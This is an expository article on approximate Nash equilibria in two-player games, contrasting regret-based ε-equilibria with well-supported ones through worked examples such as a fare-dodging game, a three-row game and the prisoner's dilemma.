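# Well-supported approximate Nash equilibria in two-player games: what the guarantee requires and what it means for regret

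## Two-player games, best responses and regret

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's payoff depends on what the others do. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategy for every player such that no player could do better by changing strategy alone. Exact equilibria are hard to compute, even with only two players, so much of the research on computing them concerns strategies that come close. How much a near-equilibrium is worth to the players depends on the measure of closeness. The usual measure is regret, the payoff a player gives up by not playing the best strategy available.

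### Two tables of payoffs

In a two-player game, the row player picks a row and the column player picks a column, each without seeing the other's choice. Each row or column is an action (many authors say "pure strategy"). Two matrices of the same shape, R and C, contain the payoffs. If the players pick row i and column j, the row player receives R_ij and the column player receives C_ij. Researchers often call this a bimatrix game.

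By convention all entries of R and C lie between 0 and 1. Any game can be rescaled to fit this convention without changing its exact equilibria, because adding a constant to all of one player's payoffs, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007, *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*).

For example, on a tram line without ticket barriers, a commuter (the row player) either pays the fare or dodges it, and an inspector (the column player) either checks the carriage or skips it. Each cell of the payoff table gives the commuter's payoff first and the inspector's second.

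| | Check | Skip |
|---|---|---|
| **Pay** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| **Dodge** | 0, 0.8 | 1, 0 |

A commuter who pays the fare gets a payoff of 0.6 whether or not the inspector checks. A commuter who dodges it gets 1 if the inspector doesn't check and 0 if the inspector does. The inspector does best by collecting a fare without the trouble of checking or by catching a dodger, and does worst when a dodger gets away.

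This is a general-sum game, meaning that the total of the two payoffs can vary from cell to cell. Here the totals run from 0.8 (Dodge, Check) to 1.4 (Pay, Skip). In a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, so C = −R. Payoffs between 0 and 1 cannot satisfy that equation unless they are all 0, so the equivalent condition is that the two payoffs have the same total in every cell. *Finding Approximate Nash Equilibria of Bimatrix Games via Payoff Queries* (Fearnley and Savani, 2013) calls this a constant-sum game. Moving from (Dodge, Check) to (Pay, Skip) raises the commuter's payoff from 0 to 0.6 and leaves the inspector's unchanged, whereas in a zero-sum game the inspector would have lost 0.6.

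### Mixed strategies and expected payoffs

No pair of single actions is stable in the fare game, so a stable outcome requires the players to randomise. If the commuter pays, the inspector prefers to skip. If the inspector skips, the commuter prefers to dodge. If the commuter dodges, the inspector prefers to check, and if the inspector checks, the commuter prefers to pay.

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. The row player's mixed strategy is denoted x, where x_i is the probability of row i, and the column player's is denoted y, where y_j is the probability of column j. The pair (x, y) is called a profile. The support of a mixed strategy is the set of actions to which it assigns positive probability. A single action counts as a mixed strategy whose support contains only that action.

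The players draw their actions independently, so the row player's expected payoff is the sum of x_i R_ij y_j over all cells. In matrix notation this is x'Ry, where the prime denotes the transpose, and the column player's expected payoff is x'Cy. The vector Ry lists the row player's expected payoff from each row against y, and x'Ry is the average of that list weighted by x. Similarly, C'x lists the column player's expected payoff from each column against x, and x'Cy is the average of that list weighted by y.

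Suppose the commuter pays half the time, x = (0.5, 0.5), and the inspector checks one day in five, y = (0.2, 0.8). Paying earns 0.6 and dodging earns 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the commuter's expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7. For the inspector, checking earns 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7 and skipping earns 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4, so the inspector's expected payoff is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.46.

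### Best responses and exact equilibrium

A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against the opponent's strategy. If an inspector checks one day in five, the commuter's best response is to dodge the fare every time, which gives an expected payoff of 0.8. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other.

That definition compares a mixed strategy with every other mixed strategy, of which there are infinitely many. The averaging step above reduces the test to a finite one. Since x'Ry is a weighted average of the entries of Ry, it can never exceed the largest of them, and it reaches the largest only if x puts all its weight on rows that attain it. So a mixed strategy is a best response exactly when every action in its support is a best response. For the row player this reads:

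if x_i > 0, then (Ry)_i = max_k (Ry)_k,

and the column player's condition is the same with C'x and y in place of Ry and x. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, stated this best-response condition for any number of players. von Stengel (2002), in *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games*, gives the two-player form above.

Both players must mix in the equilibrium of the fare game, so by this condition each must earn the same from both actions. If the inspector checks with probability q, the commuter earns 0.6 from paying and 1 − q from dodging, which are equal at q = 0.4. If the commuter pays with probability p, the inspector earns 0.6p + 0.8(1 − p) from checking and 0.8p from skipping, which are equal at p = 0.8. The equilibrium is therefore x = (0.8, 0.2) and y = (0.4, 0.6), with expected payoffs of 0.6 for the commuter and 0.64 for the inspector.

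Each player's equilibrium probabilities depend on the other player's payoffs. If a higher fare cut the commuter's payoff from paying to 0.5, the inspector would check half the time, and the commuter would still pay with probability 0.8. An equilibrium also need not be a good outcome. The pair (Pay, Skip) gives the commuter the same 0.6 and is better for the inspector, who gets 0.8, but it is not an equilibrium because a commuter who knew that nobody would check would dodge.

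Larger games can have several equilibria, and the unused actions start to matter. Von Stengel gives a game with three rows and two columns in which the row player's payoffs are (0, 6), (2, 5) and (3, 3) and the column player's are (1, 0), (0, 2) and (4, 3). (Dividing all payoffs by 6 would bring them into the usual range.) The game has three equilibria. In the first, the row player plays the first row with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, and the column player plays the columns with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The first two rows each earn 4, while the third earns 3 and so gets probability zero. In the second, the column player's probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, and the row player uses only the second and third rows, which earn 3 each. The first row earns 2 and so gets probability zero. In the third, the players play the third row and the first column. An action that is unused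 in one equilibrium can be used in another, so whether an action is good depends on the opponent's strategy.

### Existence, and the trouble with finding one

Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. The proof uses a rule for adjusting any profile. An action's gain is how much more the player would earn by switching to it entirely, or zero if switching would not help. The rule adds each action's gain to its probability, then divides by the new total so that the probabilities sum to one. At x = (0.5, 0.5) and y = (0.2, 0.8), the commuter's payoff is 0.7, so dodging has a gain of 0.1 and paying has a gain of zero. The commuter's probabilities therefore change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.5/1.1, 0.6/1.1), or roughly (0.45, 0.55).

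Any profile that the rule leaves unchanged is an equilibrium. In any mixed strategy, at least one action in the support earns no more than the average, so its gain is zero. If the rule leaves that action's probability unchanged, it must have divided by exactly one, so every gain was zero and no switch would help. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a profile exists, because the rule is continuous. But the theorem gives no efficient way to find one, as Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis (2022) stress in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/3-Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games*.

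Linear programming can find an equilibrium of a zero-sum game in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The column player does best by choosing y to make the row player's best payoff, the largest entry of Ry, as small as possible. This is a linear program, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. Here the quantity is a number u, and every entry of Ry must be at most u. A matching program gives the row player's strategy, and von Stengel shows that the two solutions together form an equilibrium.

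The same method fails in the fare game. The commuter's best payoff is the larger of 0.6 and 1 − q, so it reaches its minimum of 0.6 whenever the checking probability q is at least 0.4. Checking every carriage is therefore an optimal solution of the linear program. But it isn't part of an equilibrium, because the commuter would always pay, and the inspector would then earn 0.8 by skipping instead of 0.6 by checking. The program contains no entry of C, so it reflects the inspector's interests only where they oppose the commuter's.

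In a general-sum game, the supports of an equilibrium are not known in advance. Once both are known, the best-response condition becomes a set of linear equations and inequalities, and a linear program finds the probabilities. Chen and colleagues describe the obvious method of trying every pair of supports, which takes time exponential in the number of actions. With fifty actions per player, there are more than 10^30 pairs.

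Cleverer methods exist, but Chen and colleagues proved that finding an exact equilibrium is PPAD-complete even for two players. This means it is as hard as any problem in PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution, and it is strong evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. Researchers have therefore turned to profiles that miss equilibrium by a bounded amount. Work on better bounds continues, most recently in Li and Li (2026), *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*.

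### A player's regret

To bound the miss one has to measure it. A player's regret at a profile is the payoff of a best response minus the payoff that the player's own mixed strategy earns, with the opponent's strategy held fixed:

- row player's regret = max_i (Ry)_i − x'Ry
- column player's regret = max_j (C'x)_j − x'Cy

At x = (0.5, 0.5) and y = (0.2, 0.8), the commuter's strategy earns 0.7 and a best response would earn 0.8, so the commuter's regret is 0.1. The inspector's strategy earns 0.46 and always checking would earn 0.7, so the inspector's regret is 0.24. The regret of the whole profile is usually taken to be the larger of the two, here 0.24. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey, defines it as the largest regret of any player, for any number of players. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so does regret. A player's regret is the largest of the gains in Nash's adjustment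 rule.

Regret compares a player's payoff with the best the player could get against the opponent's strategy, not with the equilibrium payoff. The commuter in this example earns 0.7, more than the 0.6 of the equilibrium, but still has a regret of 0.1, because dodging every time would have earned 0.8.

A player's regret depends on both players' strategies. Suppose the inspector plays the equilibrium strategy (0.4, 0.6) but the commuter pays only half the time. Both of the commuter's actions earn 0.6, so the commuter would have zero regret with any mixture of them. The inspector earns 0.7 from checking and 0.4 from skipping, so the inspector's mixture earns 0.52, a regret of 0.18. The commuter's deviation doesn't lower his own payoff, but the two strategies are no longer an equilibrium, which requires both players to have zero regret.

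"Regret" has a second meaning in the study of learning, where a player faces the same decision repeatedly. *From External to Internal Regret* (Blum and Mansour, 2007) describes external regret, which compares a learning algorithm's performance over the whole sequence with that of the best single action in hindsight. The regret defined above instead concerns a single strategy profile.

Fearnley and Savani point out that, in a given strategy profile, both players have zero regret exactly when every action in each player's support is a best response to the other player's strategy. Either condition can therefore define an exact equilibrium. If we allow a small shortfall, we must decide whether it applies to the payoff of the mixed strategy as a whole or separately to every action in its support.

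## The support condition: average regret and worst regret

An ε-approximate Nash equilibrium, or ε-NE, applies the allowance to the mixed strategy as a whole: each player's regret is at most ε. An ε-well-supported Nash equilibrium, or ε-WSNE, applies it to each action separately: every action in either player's support earns within ε of a best response. In symbols, for a profile (x, y):

| | ε-NE | ε-WSNE |
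|---|---|---|
| Row player | max_k (Ry)_k − x'Ry ≤ ε | if x_i > 0, then (Ry)_i ≥ max_k (Ry)_k − ε |
| Column player | max_k (C'x)_k − x'Cy ≤ ε | if y_j > 0, then (C'x)_j ≥ max_k (C'x)_k − ε |

*Approximate Well-supported Nash Equilibria Below Two-thirds* (Fearnley, Goldberg and colleagues, 2012) calls an action an ε-best response if it earns within ε of the best payoff. In an ε-WSNE, both players use only ε-best responses. Researchers have studied the ε-NE much more than the ε-WSNE.

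At ε = 0 both definitions describe an exact equilibrium. Every game has an exact equilibrium, which also meets both definitions for every larger ε, so an ε-WSNE exists however small ε is. At ε = 1 every pair of strategies meets both definitions, because payoffs between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1.

In the fare game, the profile in which the commuter pays half the time and the inspector checks one day in five has regrets of 0.1 and 0.24, so it is a 0.24-NE. But the inspector sometimes skips, and skipping earns 0.3 less than checking, so the profile is an ε-WSNE only when ε is at least 0.3.

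### Regret as an average of action gaps

The action gap of a row is how much less it earns than a best response against the column player's current strategy:

g_i = max_k (Ry)_k − (Ry)_i.

A gap is never negative, and a best response has a gap of zero. To find the average gap under the row player's own probabilities, multiply each gap by x_i and add up. Since the probabilities sum to one,

Σ x_i g_i = max_k (Ry)_k − Σ x_i (Ry)_i = max_k (Ry)_k − x'Ry,

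which is the row player's regret. The same calculation with C'x and y gives the column player's. The inspector, for example, checks with probability 0.2 at a gap of 0 and skips with probability 0.8 at a gap of 0.3, and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.

An ε-NE therefore bounds the average gap of the actions a player uses, and an ε-WSNE bounds the largest. An action's gap is the regret the player would have by always playing it, so these are bounds on the average and worst regret of those actions.

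An average never exceeds its largest term, so every ε-WSNE is an ε-NE. The two definitions agree when all the actions in each player's support have the same gap, and in particular when each player uses a single action.

The converse fails, because a large gap can hide in an average if its weight is small. The identity also shows how small that weight must be. Let P be the total probability that a player puts on actions with a gap of t or more. These actions contribute at least tP to the player's regret, and the other actions cannot contribute less than zero. In an ε-NE the regret is at most ε, so tP ≤ ε, which gives

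P ≤ ε/t.

In a 0.05-NE, a player can put at most 0.05 probability on actions with a gap of 1, at most 0.1 on actions with a gap of 0.5 or more, and at most 0.5 on actions with a gap of 0.1 or more. The player can put any probability on actions with a gap of 0.05 or less.

Chen and colleagues use this bound to prove that the two notions are polynomially related. If each player's regret is at most ε²/8, then actions with a gap of ε/2 or more have total probability at most ε/4. Because this probability is small, a player can drop those actions without changing the opponent's payoffs much, which is the idea behind turning an approximate equilibrium into a well-supported one.

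The same inequality implies that an action played with probability p in an ε-NE has a gap of at most ε/p. If every action in both supports has probability at least p, the profile is therefore an (ε/p)-WSNE. The gap of an action in the support can exceed ε by a wide margin only when a player uses some actions rarely or when ε is large.

*A Note on Approximate Nash Equilibria*, by Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou, describes a simple method that illustrates the case of large ε. The row player mixes evenly between an arbitrary row and a best response to the column player's action, which guarantees a regret of at most 0.5. But the arbitrary row may earn 0 where the best response earns 1. The row player then puts probability one half on an action with the largest possible gap, so the profile is a well-supported equilibrium only for ε = 1, a condition that every profile meets.

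### The three-row game

A small game shows how far apart average regret and worst regret can be when ε is small. The row player has rows T, M and B (top, middle, bottom), and the column player has columns L and R (left, right). Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **M** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Rows T and M alone are a game of matching pennies, in which one player wins 1 and the other gets 0. Row B always gives the row player 0. In the only exact equilibrium, the row player mixes evenly between T and M and the column player between L and R, and each has an expected payoff of 0.5.

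Now let the row player put a little probability on B, with x = (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) and y = (0.5, 0.5).

| Action | Probability | Expected payoff | Gap | Probability × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| M | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| L | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Each player's regret is 0.05, so the profile is a 0.05-NE. The gap of B is 0.5, so the profile is an ε-WSNE only for ε ≥ 0.5, which is ten times as large. The row player's regret comes entirely from a bad action played rarely, and the column player's from a slightly inferior action played half the time. The row player attains the ε/t bound exactly, since B has probability 0.05/0.5 = 0.10.

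Lowering the probability on B reduces the regret but doesn't change B's gap. If the row player plays B with probability p and splits the rest evenly between T and M, L earns (1 + p)/2 and R earns (1 − p)/2, so R has a gap of p. Each player's regret is p/2.

| Probability of B | Each player's regret | Gap of B | Gap of column R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
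| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.001 |

For any ε above zero, this game has an ε-NE that fails the support condition at every level below 0.5. When p reaches zero, B is no longer in the support, and the largest gap jumps from 0.5 to 0.

Regret has no such jumps. Li and Li note that if one player's strategy is held fixed, both players' regrets are convex functions of the other's strategy. These functions are built from averages and maximums of linear functions, so a small change in probabilities causes only a small change in regret. This makes the larger of the two regrets convenient for an algorithm to minimise. The largest gap in the support is harder to work with because it depends on whether a probability is exactly zero.

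An even mixture of T and M strictly dominates row B, because it earns 0.5 against each column while B earns 0. Neither T nor M strictly dominates B alone, because T earns 0 against R and M earns 0 against L. Against any mixed strategy y, T earns the probability of L and M earns the probability of R. These probabilities add up to 1, so the better of the two rows earns at least 0.5, and B always has a gap of at least 0.5. No ε-WSNE with ε below 0.5 can therefore include B, but an ε-NE can include it with probability up to 2ε.

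### Why the condition covers every action in the support

The support condition is what results from adding ε to the best-response condition for an exact equilibrium. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, write the exact condition as a comparison between pairs of actions: if one action earns more than another, the player gives the worse one probability zero. In their relaxed condition, the worse action gets probability zero if the other earns more than it by over ε. For the row player this reads:

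if (Ry)_j > (Ry)_k + ε, then x_k = 0.

To check it, it is enough to compare each action with a best response, which brings back the definition in terms of the maximum.

An ε-NE relaxes the condition that neither player can gain by switching strategy. This condition is equivalent to the support condition when ε is zero, but a small average regret does not mean that every action played has small regret. Daskalakis (2013), in *On the Complexity of Approximating a Nash Equilibrium*, observes that a player can always add a poor action to a mixed strategy at a tiny probability, with only a trivial effect on the expected payoff.

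The support condition applies to every action a player uses with positive probability. Its drawback is that it treats an action played once in a million rounds like one played every time, but exempting rarely used actions could exempt the whole strategy. For example, a rule that ignored every action with a probability below 1% would test nothing in a strategy spread evenly over 200 actions, because each has a probability of 0.5%.

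Because the size of a positive probability doesn't matter, a player can rearrange probabilities within the support without affecting the test of that player's own actions. Whether x passes against y depends on y and on which rows x uses, and the probabilities in x matter only for the column player's test. Fearnley and colleagues use this in their algorithm, which rearranges both players' probabilities at the same time, each to improve matters for the other player.

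In the three-row game, the row player can move 0.05 of probability from M to T, which gives x = (0.50, 0.40, 0.10). Columns L and R then both earn 0.5, so column R no longer has a gap. The row player's gaps do not change, because y is the same. B's gap is smallest, at 0.5, when the column player mixes evenly, so 0.5 is the smallest ε that any profile with these two supports can reach. In a larger game, a linear program can find this value for given supports, much as one finds an exact equilibrium, except that it minimises ε.

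### Which dominated actions it excludes

The argument about row B applies to any action dominated by more than ε. Suppose some mixed strategy earns more than ε above row i against every column. Then it also does so against every mixture of columns, and the best single row earns at least as much as that strategy. Row i therefore has a gap above ε against any opponent, so no ε-WSNE can play it with positive probability.

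The margin of row i is the largest amount by which some mixed strategy is sure to beat it, whichever column the column player picks. By the minimax theorem for zero-sum games, the column player has a strategy against which the gap of row i equals that margin. So if the margin is ε or less, row i meets the support condition against at least one of the column player's strategies. Whether row i can appear in an ε-WSNE depends on whether the column player's payoffs allow such a strategy.

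The prisoner's dilemma has a dominated action whose gap is always the same. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou give a version of it in a magazine article, also titled *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*. Adding 5 to all their payoffs and dividing by 6 gives:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 5/6, 5/6 | 0, 1 |
| **Defect** | 1, 0 | 1/6, 1/6 |

Defecting earns 1/6 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. For ε below 1/6, the only ε-WSNE is for both players to defect, which is also the only exact equilibrium. For ε of 1/6 or more, every profile is an ε-WSNE, including the one in which both players always cooperate and earn 5/6 each. In a 0.05-NE, each player can cooperate with probability up to 0.3, because the ε/t bound is 0.05 divided by 1/6.

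The example also shows that an ε-WSNE can be far from any exact equilibrium, as Daskalakis and colleagues warn in the 2009 paper. The condition limits how much worse than a best response each action played can be, so a dominated action that is only slightly worse can take all of the probability.

Excluding one action can also lead to excluding others. If the row player never uses B in an ε-WSNE, the column player's expected payoffs depend only on the remaining rows. A column is then excluded too if some other strategy beats it by more than ε on each of those rows, even if the column does well against B. Removing that column may in turn exclude more rows. In an ε-NE, this reasoning gets slightly weaker at each step because the players may still put some probability on the actions excluded in the previous step.

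### Origin of the notion and its changing name

The support condition entered computer science through work on how hard it is to find an equilibrium. In *Reducibility Among Equilibrium Problems*, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2005) showed that a method for solving four-player games would also solve games with any fixed number of players. They defined an exact equilibrium by the pairwise rule that an action has probability zero if another action earns more.

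A month later, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2005), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, the first version of the 2009 paper, added ε to the rule. They needed a tolerance because in some games with three or more players, every equilibrium has irrational probabilities, which cannot be written as fractions. The pairwise form suited their hardness proof because it gives zero probability, not just low probability, to any action that is more than ε worse than another. They called a strategy profile that meets this relaxed rule an "ε-Nash equilibrium".

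Others were already using similar names for the regret condition. To avoid confusion, Chen and colleagues renamed the support condition the "ε-well-supported Nash equilibrium". Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou also called it "well-supported", in their note of 2006, and credited the notion to the conference versions of the two 2005 papers. The old name survived all the same, and later papers have used "ε-Nash equilibrium" for both notions:

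| Work | Support condition | Regret condition |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2007 | ε-well-supported Nash equilibrium | ε-approximate Nash equilibrium |
| Daskalakis and colleagues, 2009 | **ε-Nash equilibrium**, short for ε-approximately well-supported | ε-approximate Nash equilibrium |
| Fearnley and colleagues, 2012 | ε-well-supported Nash equilibrium | **ε-Nash equilibrium** |
| Daskalakis, 2013 | **ε-Nash equilibrium** | ε-approximate Nash equilibrium |

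The magazine article uses "ε-Nash equilibrium" for both the regret condition and the support condition. In its main text, the term means a profile in which no player can gain more than ε by switching, while a box of formulas uses it for the support condition. More recently, *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games* (Batziou, Fearnley and colleagues, 2026) uses "ε-Nash equilibrium" for the regret condition and "ε-well-supported Nash equilibrium" for the support condition, which is stronger.

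In 2013 Daskalakis reported that the best polynomial-time algorithms then known for two-player games found a 0.34-approximate Nash equilibrium and a 0.66-Nash equilibrium. Despite the similar names, 0.34 bounds the regret and 0.66 bounds the largest gap in the support, so the larger number does not by itself make the second algorithm worse.

Every ε-WSNE is an ε-NE, so an algorithm that finds an ε-WSNE gives a stronger guarantee than one that finds an ε-NE at the same ε. For hardness, a result about ε-NE is the stronger one, because if finding any ε-NE is hard, finding an ε-WSNE is at least as hard. Rubinstein's earlier work dealt with well-supported equilibria, and in *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014) he counts it as an improvement that his hardness result for games with many players also covers ε-NE.

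## What the guarantee gives each player

Each player in a profile has their own regret and their own largest action gap. The profile's ε is the larger of the two players' values, so it describes only the player with the weaker guarantee. The other player's guarantee may be much better, which is a reason to report both players' values.

Fearnley and colleagues compute a separate bound for each player when they look for the best pair of single actions, and the larger bound is the ε of the pair. When the players mix, a player's regret and largest gap can differ, so each player has two figures. Two profiles from the earlier examples give:

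| Profile | Player | Regret | Largest gap in the support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fare game, x = (0.5, 0.5), y = (0.2, 0.8) | Commuter | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| | Inspector | 0.24 | 0.3 |
| Three-row game, x = (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), y = (0.5, 0.5) | Row player | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| | Column player | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The three-row profile satisfies the support condition only for ε of at least 0.5, because the row player sometimes plays row B, whose expected payoff is 0.5 below that of the best row. The column player has a stronger guarantee, since every column they play is within 0.1 of the best column.

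The simple method of Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou gives a larger difference between the two players' gaps. The row player's largest gap can be 1, but the column player uses only one column, and its gap is at most 0.5.

A player can always reduce their own regret to zero by switching to a best response, but this may increase the other player's regret. If the commuter in the first profile dodges every time, the commuter's regret falls from 0.1 to 0. The inspector, who still checks one day in five, now earns 0.16 but would earn 0.8 by checking every day, so the inspector's regret rises from 0.24 to 0.64.

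### Before and after the draw

A player using a mixed strategy draws an action at random and then takes it. In *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013), an ε-NE requires the mixed strategy's expected payoff to be within ε of the best possible against the opponent's strategy, while an ε-WSNE requires this of every action the player might draw.

Before the players draw their pure strategies, approximate and well-supported approximate Nash equilibria both guarantee that no player can gain more than ε in expectation by changing strategy. In the three-row profile, the row player can gain at most 0.05. Nine times in ten, the draw gives T or M, and the row player has no reason to switch. One time in ten, it gives B, which has an expected payoff of 0, while T or M would give 0.5. These expected payoffs are the same as before the draw, because the row player has learned nothing new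 about what the column player will do.

| Moment | Most a switch can gain in a 0.05-NE | Most a switch can gain in a 0.05-WSNE |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| After the player's own draw | 1 | 0.05 |
| After both players' draws | 1 | 1 |

Even in an exact equilibrium, a player can regret their action after seeing what the opponent played. In matching pennies, the loser of a round would always have won by picking the other action.

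When ε represents the effort of switching strategies, it matters whether players can reconsider before or after drawing their pure strategies. A player may accept an approximate equilibrium because the gain from switching is smaller than that effort. Suppose the effort is equivalent to a payoff of 0.05 for each player in the three-row game, and each can reconsider after drawing. The row player then never plays B, because dropping it gains 0.5. The column player, expecting the row player's original mixture, switches to L whenever R is drawn, which is half the time, because L earns 0.10 more. The column player therefore always plays L, against which M earns 0 and T earns 1. Although neither player had a reason to switch before drawing, they no longer play the original profile once they can reconsider afterward. In a 0.05-WSNE, no draw gives either player a gain from switching that exceeds the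 effort.

The ε-NE guarantee holds in full for a player who commits in advance, for example by having a program draw an action from the strategy and play it. Without such a commitment, the player must be willing to play whichever action is drawn, and only the support condition ensures that switching to another action would gain at most ε in expected payoff.

### A hundred rounds

Some of this difference averages out when the players repeat the game. Suppose they play the three-row profile for 100 rounds, drawing independently each time. Row B comes up 10 times on average, and the chance that it never comes up is 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. Each appearance lowers the row player's expected payoff by 0.5, so the total regret is half the number of times B appears, or 5 on average.

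The total exceeds 5 in about 42% of runs and reaches 8 or more in about 4%. It can be at most 50, which happens if the player draws B every time.

In a 0.05-WSNE, every action a player can draw has a gap of at most 0.05, so the player's total gap over 100 rounds is at most 5 whichever actions they draw. A 0.05-Nash equilibrium guarantees only that the expected total is at most 5.

The column player in the three-row profile also has an expected total of 5, from about 50 draws of column R at 0.10 each. This total varies much less, with a standard deviation of 0.5 against the row player's 1.5, and it can never exceed 10. Players with equal regret can therefore face quite different risks, and the largest gap distinguishes these cases.

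Over longer runs, the row player's total also varies less relative to its size. With 10,000 rounds, the expected total is 500 and the standard deviation is 15, which is 3% of the expected total instead of 30%. For a player who cares only about the sum of many payoffs, an ε-NE is almost as good as an ε-WSNE with the same ε. The difference matters most over a few rounds, or where one bad round does lasting harm.

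In both cases, actual winnings also depend on which columns the opponent happens to draw. These totals leave out that luck because they compare expected payoffs against the column player's mixture, so a player who follows the exact equilibrium has zero regret in every round even after losing all 100. (External regret, the measure used in the study of learning, does take the opponent's actual choices into account.) In the three-row profile, the row player wins 45 of the 100 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. Without B the average would be 50. The difference is about one standard deviation, so a single run of 100 rounds would seldom reveal it.

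### Losses that are far off

Radner (1980), in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, studied an industry in which a few firms choose their outputs over a fixed number of periods and total output sets the price. Firms in a cartel hold back output to keep the price high, but each is tempted to produce more. Radner assumed that firms settle for responses close to optimal. If the industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms, there are equilibria in which the cartel survives for any given length of time. If there are many firms relative to the industry's lifetime, every equilibrium is close to the competitive one.

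Radner measures the gain from a deviation by discounting it back to the start of the game. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, call an equilibrium under this measure an "ex ante" ε-equilibrium. In their stricter "contemporaneous" ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating, measured at the moment of the deviation. Both tests apply after every possible history of play.

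Their example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. The players repeat the game N + 1 times, and each round counts δ times as much as the round before, where δ is slightly below 1. Both cooperate until someone defects, and from then on both defect. The only profitable deviation is to defect in the last round, which gains 1 at the time but only δ^N when discounted to the first round. With δ = 0.95 and N = 100, that is about 0.006, so the strategies pass the ex ante test at ε = 0.01. They fail the contemporaneous test at every ε below 1.

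The discount gives a large loss a small weight, as a small probability does in an ε-NE. This leniency does not depend on strategic interaction, as another of their examples shows. A single player chooses in each period between continuing, which brings no loss, and stopping, which ends the game with a loss of 1. With δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, a plan to stop in period 29 passes the ex ante test, because 0.9^29 is about 0.047. The plan fails the contemporaneous test for any ε below 1.

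Mailath and colleagues prove that in any fixed finite game where no player randomises, the two tests accept the same strategies once ε is small enough. This is because the last round has a fixed weight, and a small enough ε is below it. Radner obtains cooperation at arbitrarily small ε only by making the game longer as ε shrinks. But a player who randomises can choose row B with arbitrarily small probability, so row B can appear in an ε-NE at every positive ε.

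The contemporaneous test also differs from the support condition. It compares whole strategies from a given moment onwards, not the results of single draws, and in a one-round game it reduces to the ε-NE. In the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player could still cooperate with probability ε, because cooperating loses 1 and the average loss is therefore ε. Mailath and colleagues acknowledge this kind of case and report a referee's remedy, in which nature draws a random number and the player sees it before choosing an action. If we judge the choice at that point, each action must be within ε of the best on its own, which is the support condition.

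Economists still use both tests, and the two can require very different values of ε. *Approximate perfect equilibria in finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with asymmetric players* (Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour, 2026) gives a 20-round example in which a player gets 10 a round from mutual cooperation and 15 from defecting against a cooperator. The players' discount factors are 0.9 and 0.45. Each punishes a first defection for a few rounds and then returns to cooperation. These strategies form an ex ante ε-equilibrium when ε is at least 0.675 and a contemporaneous one when ε is at least 5.

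The profile's ε of 0.675 is the patient player's last-round gain of 5 multiplied by 0.9^19. The impatient player's discounted gain is 5 × 0.45^19, or about 0.0000013. So ε overstates the impatient player's incentive to deviate, as seen from the start, by a factor of about half a million.

### If the opponent changes strategy

All these guarantees depend on the opponent's current strategy, and they imply a minimum payoff while the opponent keeps to it. Let v_r be the row player's security level, the highest expected payoff that some strategy guarantees whatever the column player does. That strategy earns at least v_r against the column player's strategy y, so a best response to y does too. A row player with regret ε_r therefore earns at least v_r − ε_r. If instead the player's largest gap is ε_r, every action in the support earns at least v_r − ε_r. In the three-row game, the row player's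 security level is 0.5. The 0.05-NE gives the row player exactly 0.45, the minimum for a regret of 0.05, while row B earns 0.

If the opponent switches strategies, this minimum may no longer hold. In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can only catch together, and a hare, which either can catch alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 1, 1 | 0, 0.5 |
| **Hare** | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

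It is an exact equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, so this is an ε-WSNE even at ε = 0. But a player who hunts stag gets nothing if the other hunts hare, although hunting hare would have guaranteed 0.5. The other player would lose 0.5 by switching to hare and so has a reason not to, but this doesn't help the stag hunter if the other makes a mistake or has different payoffs from those in the table.

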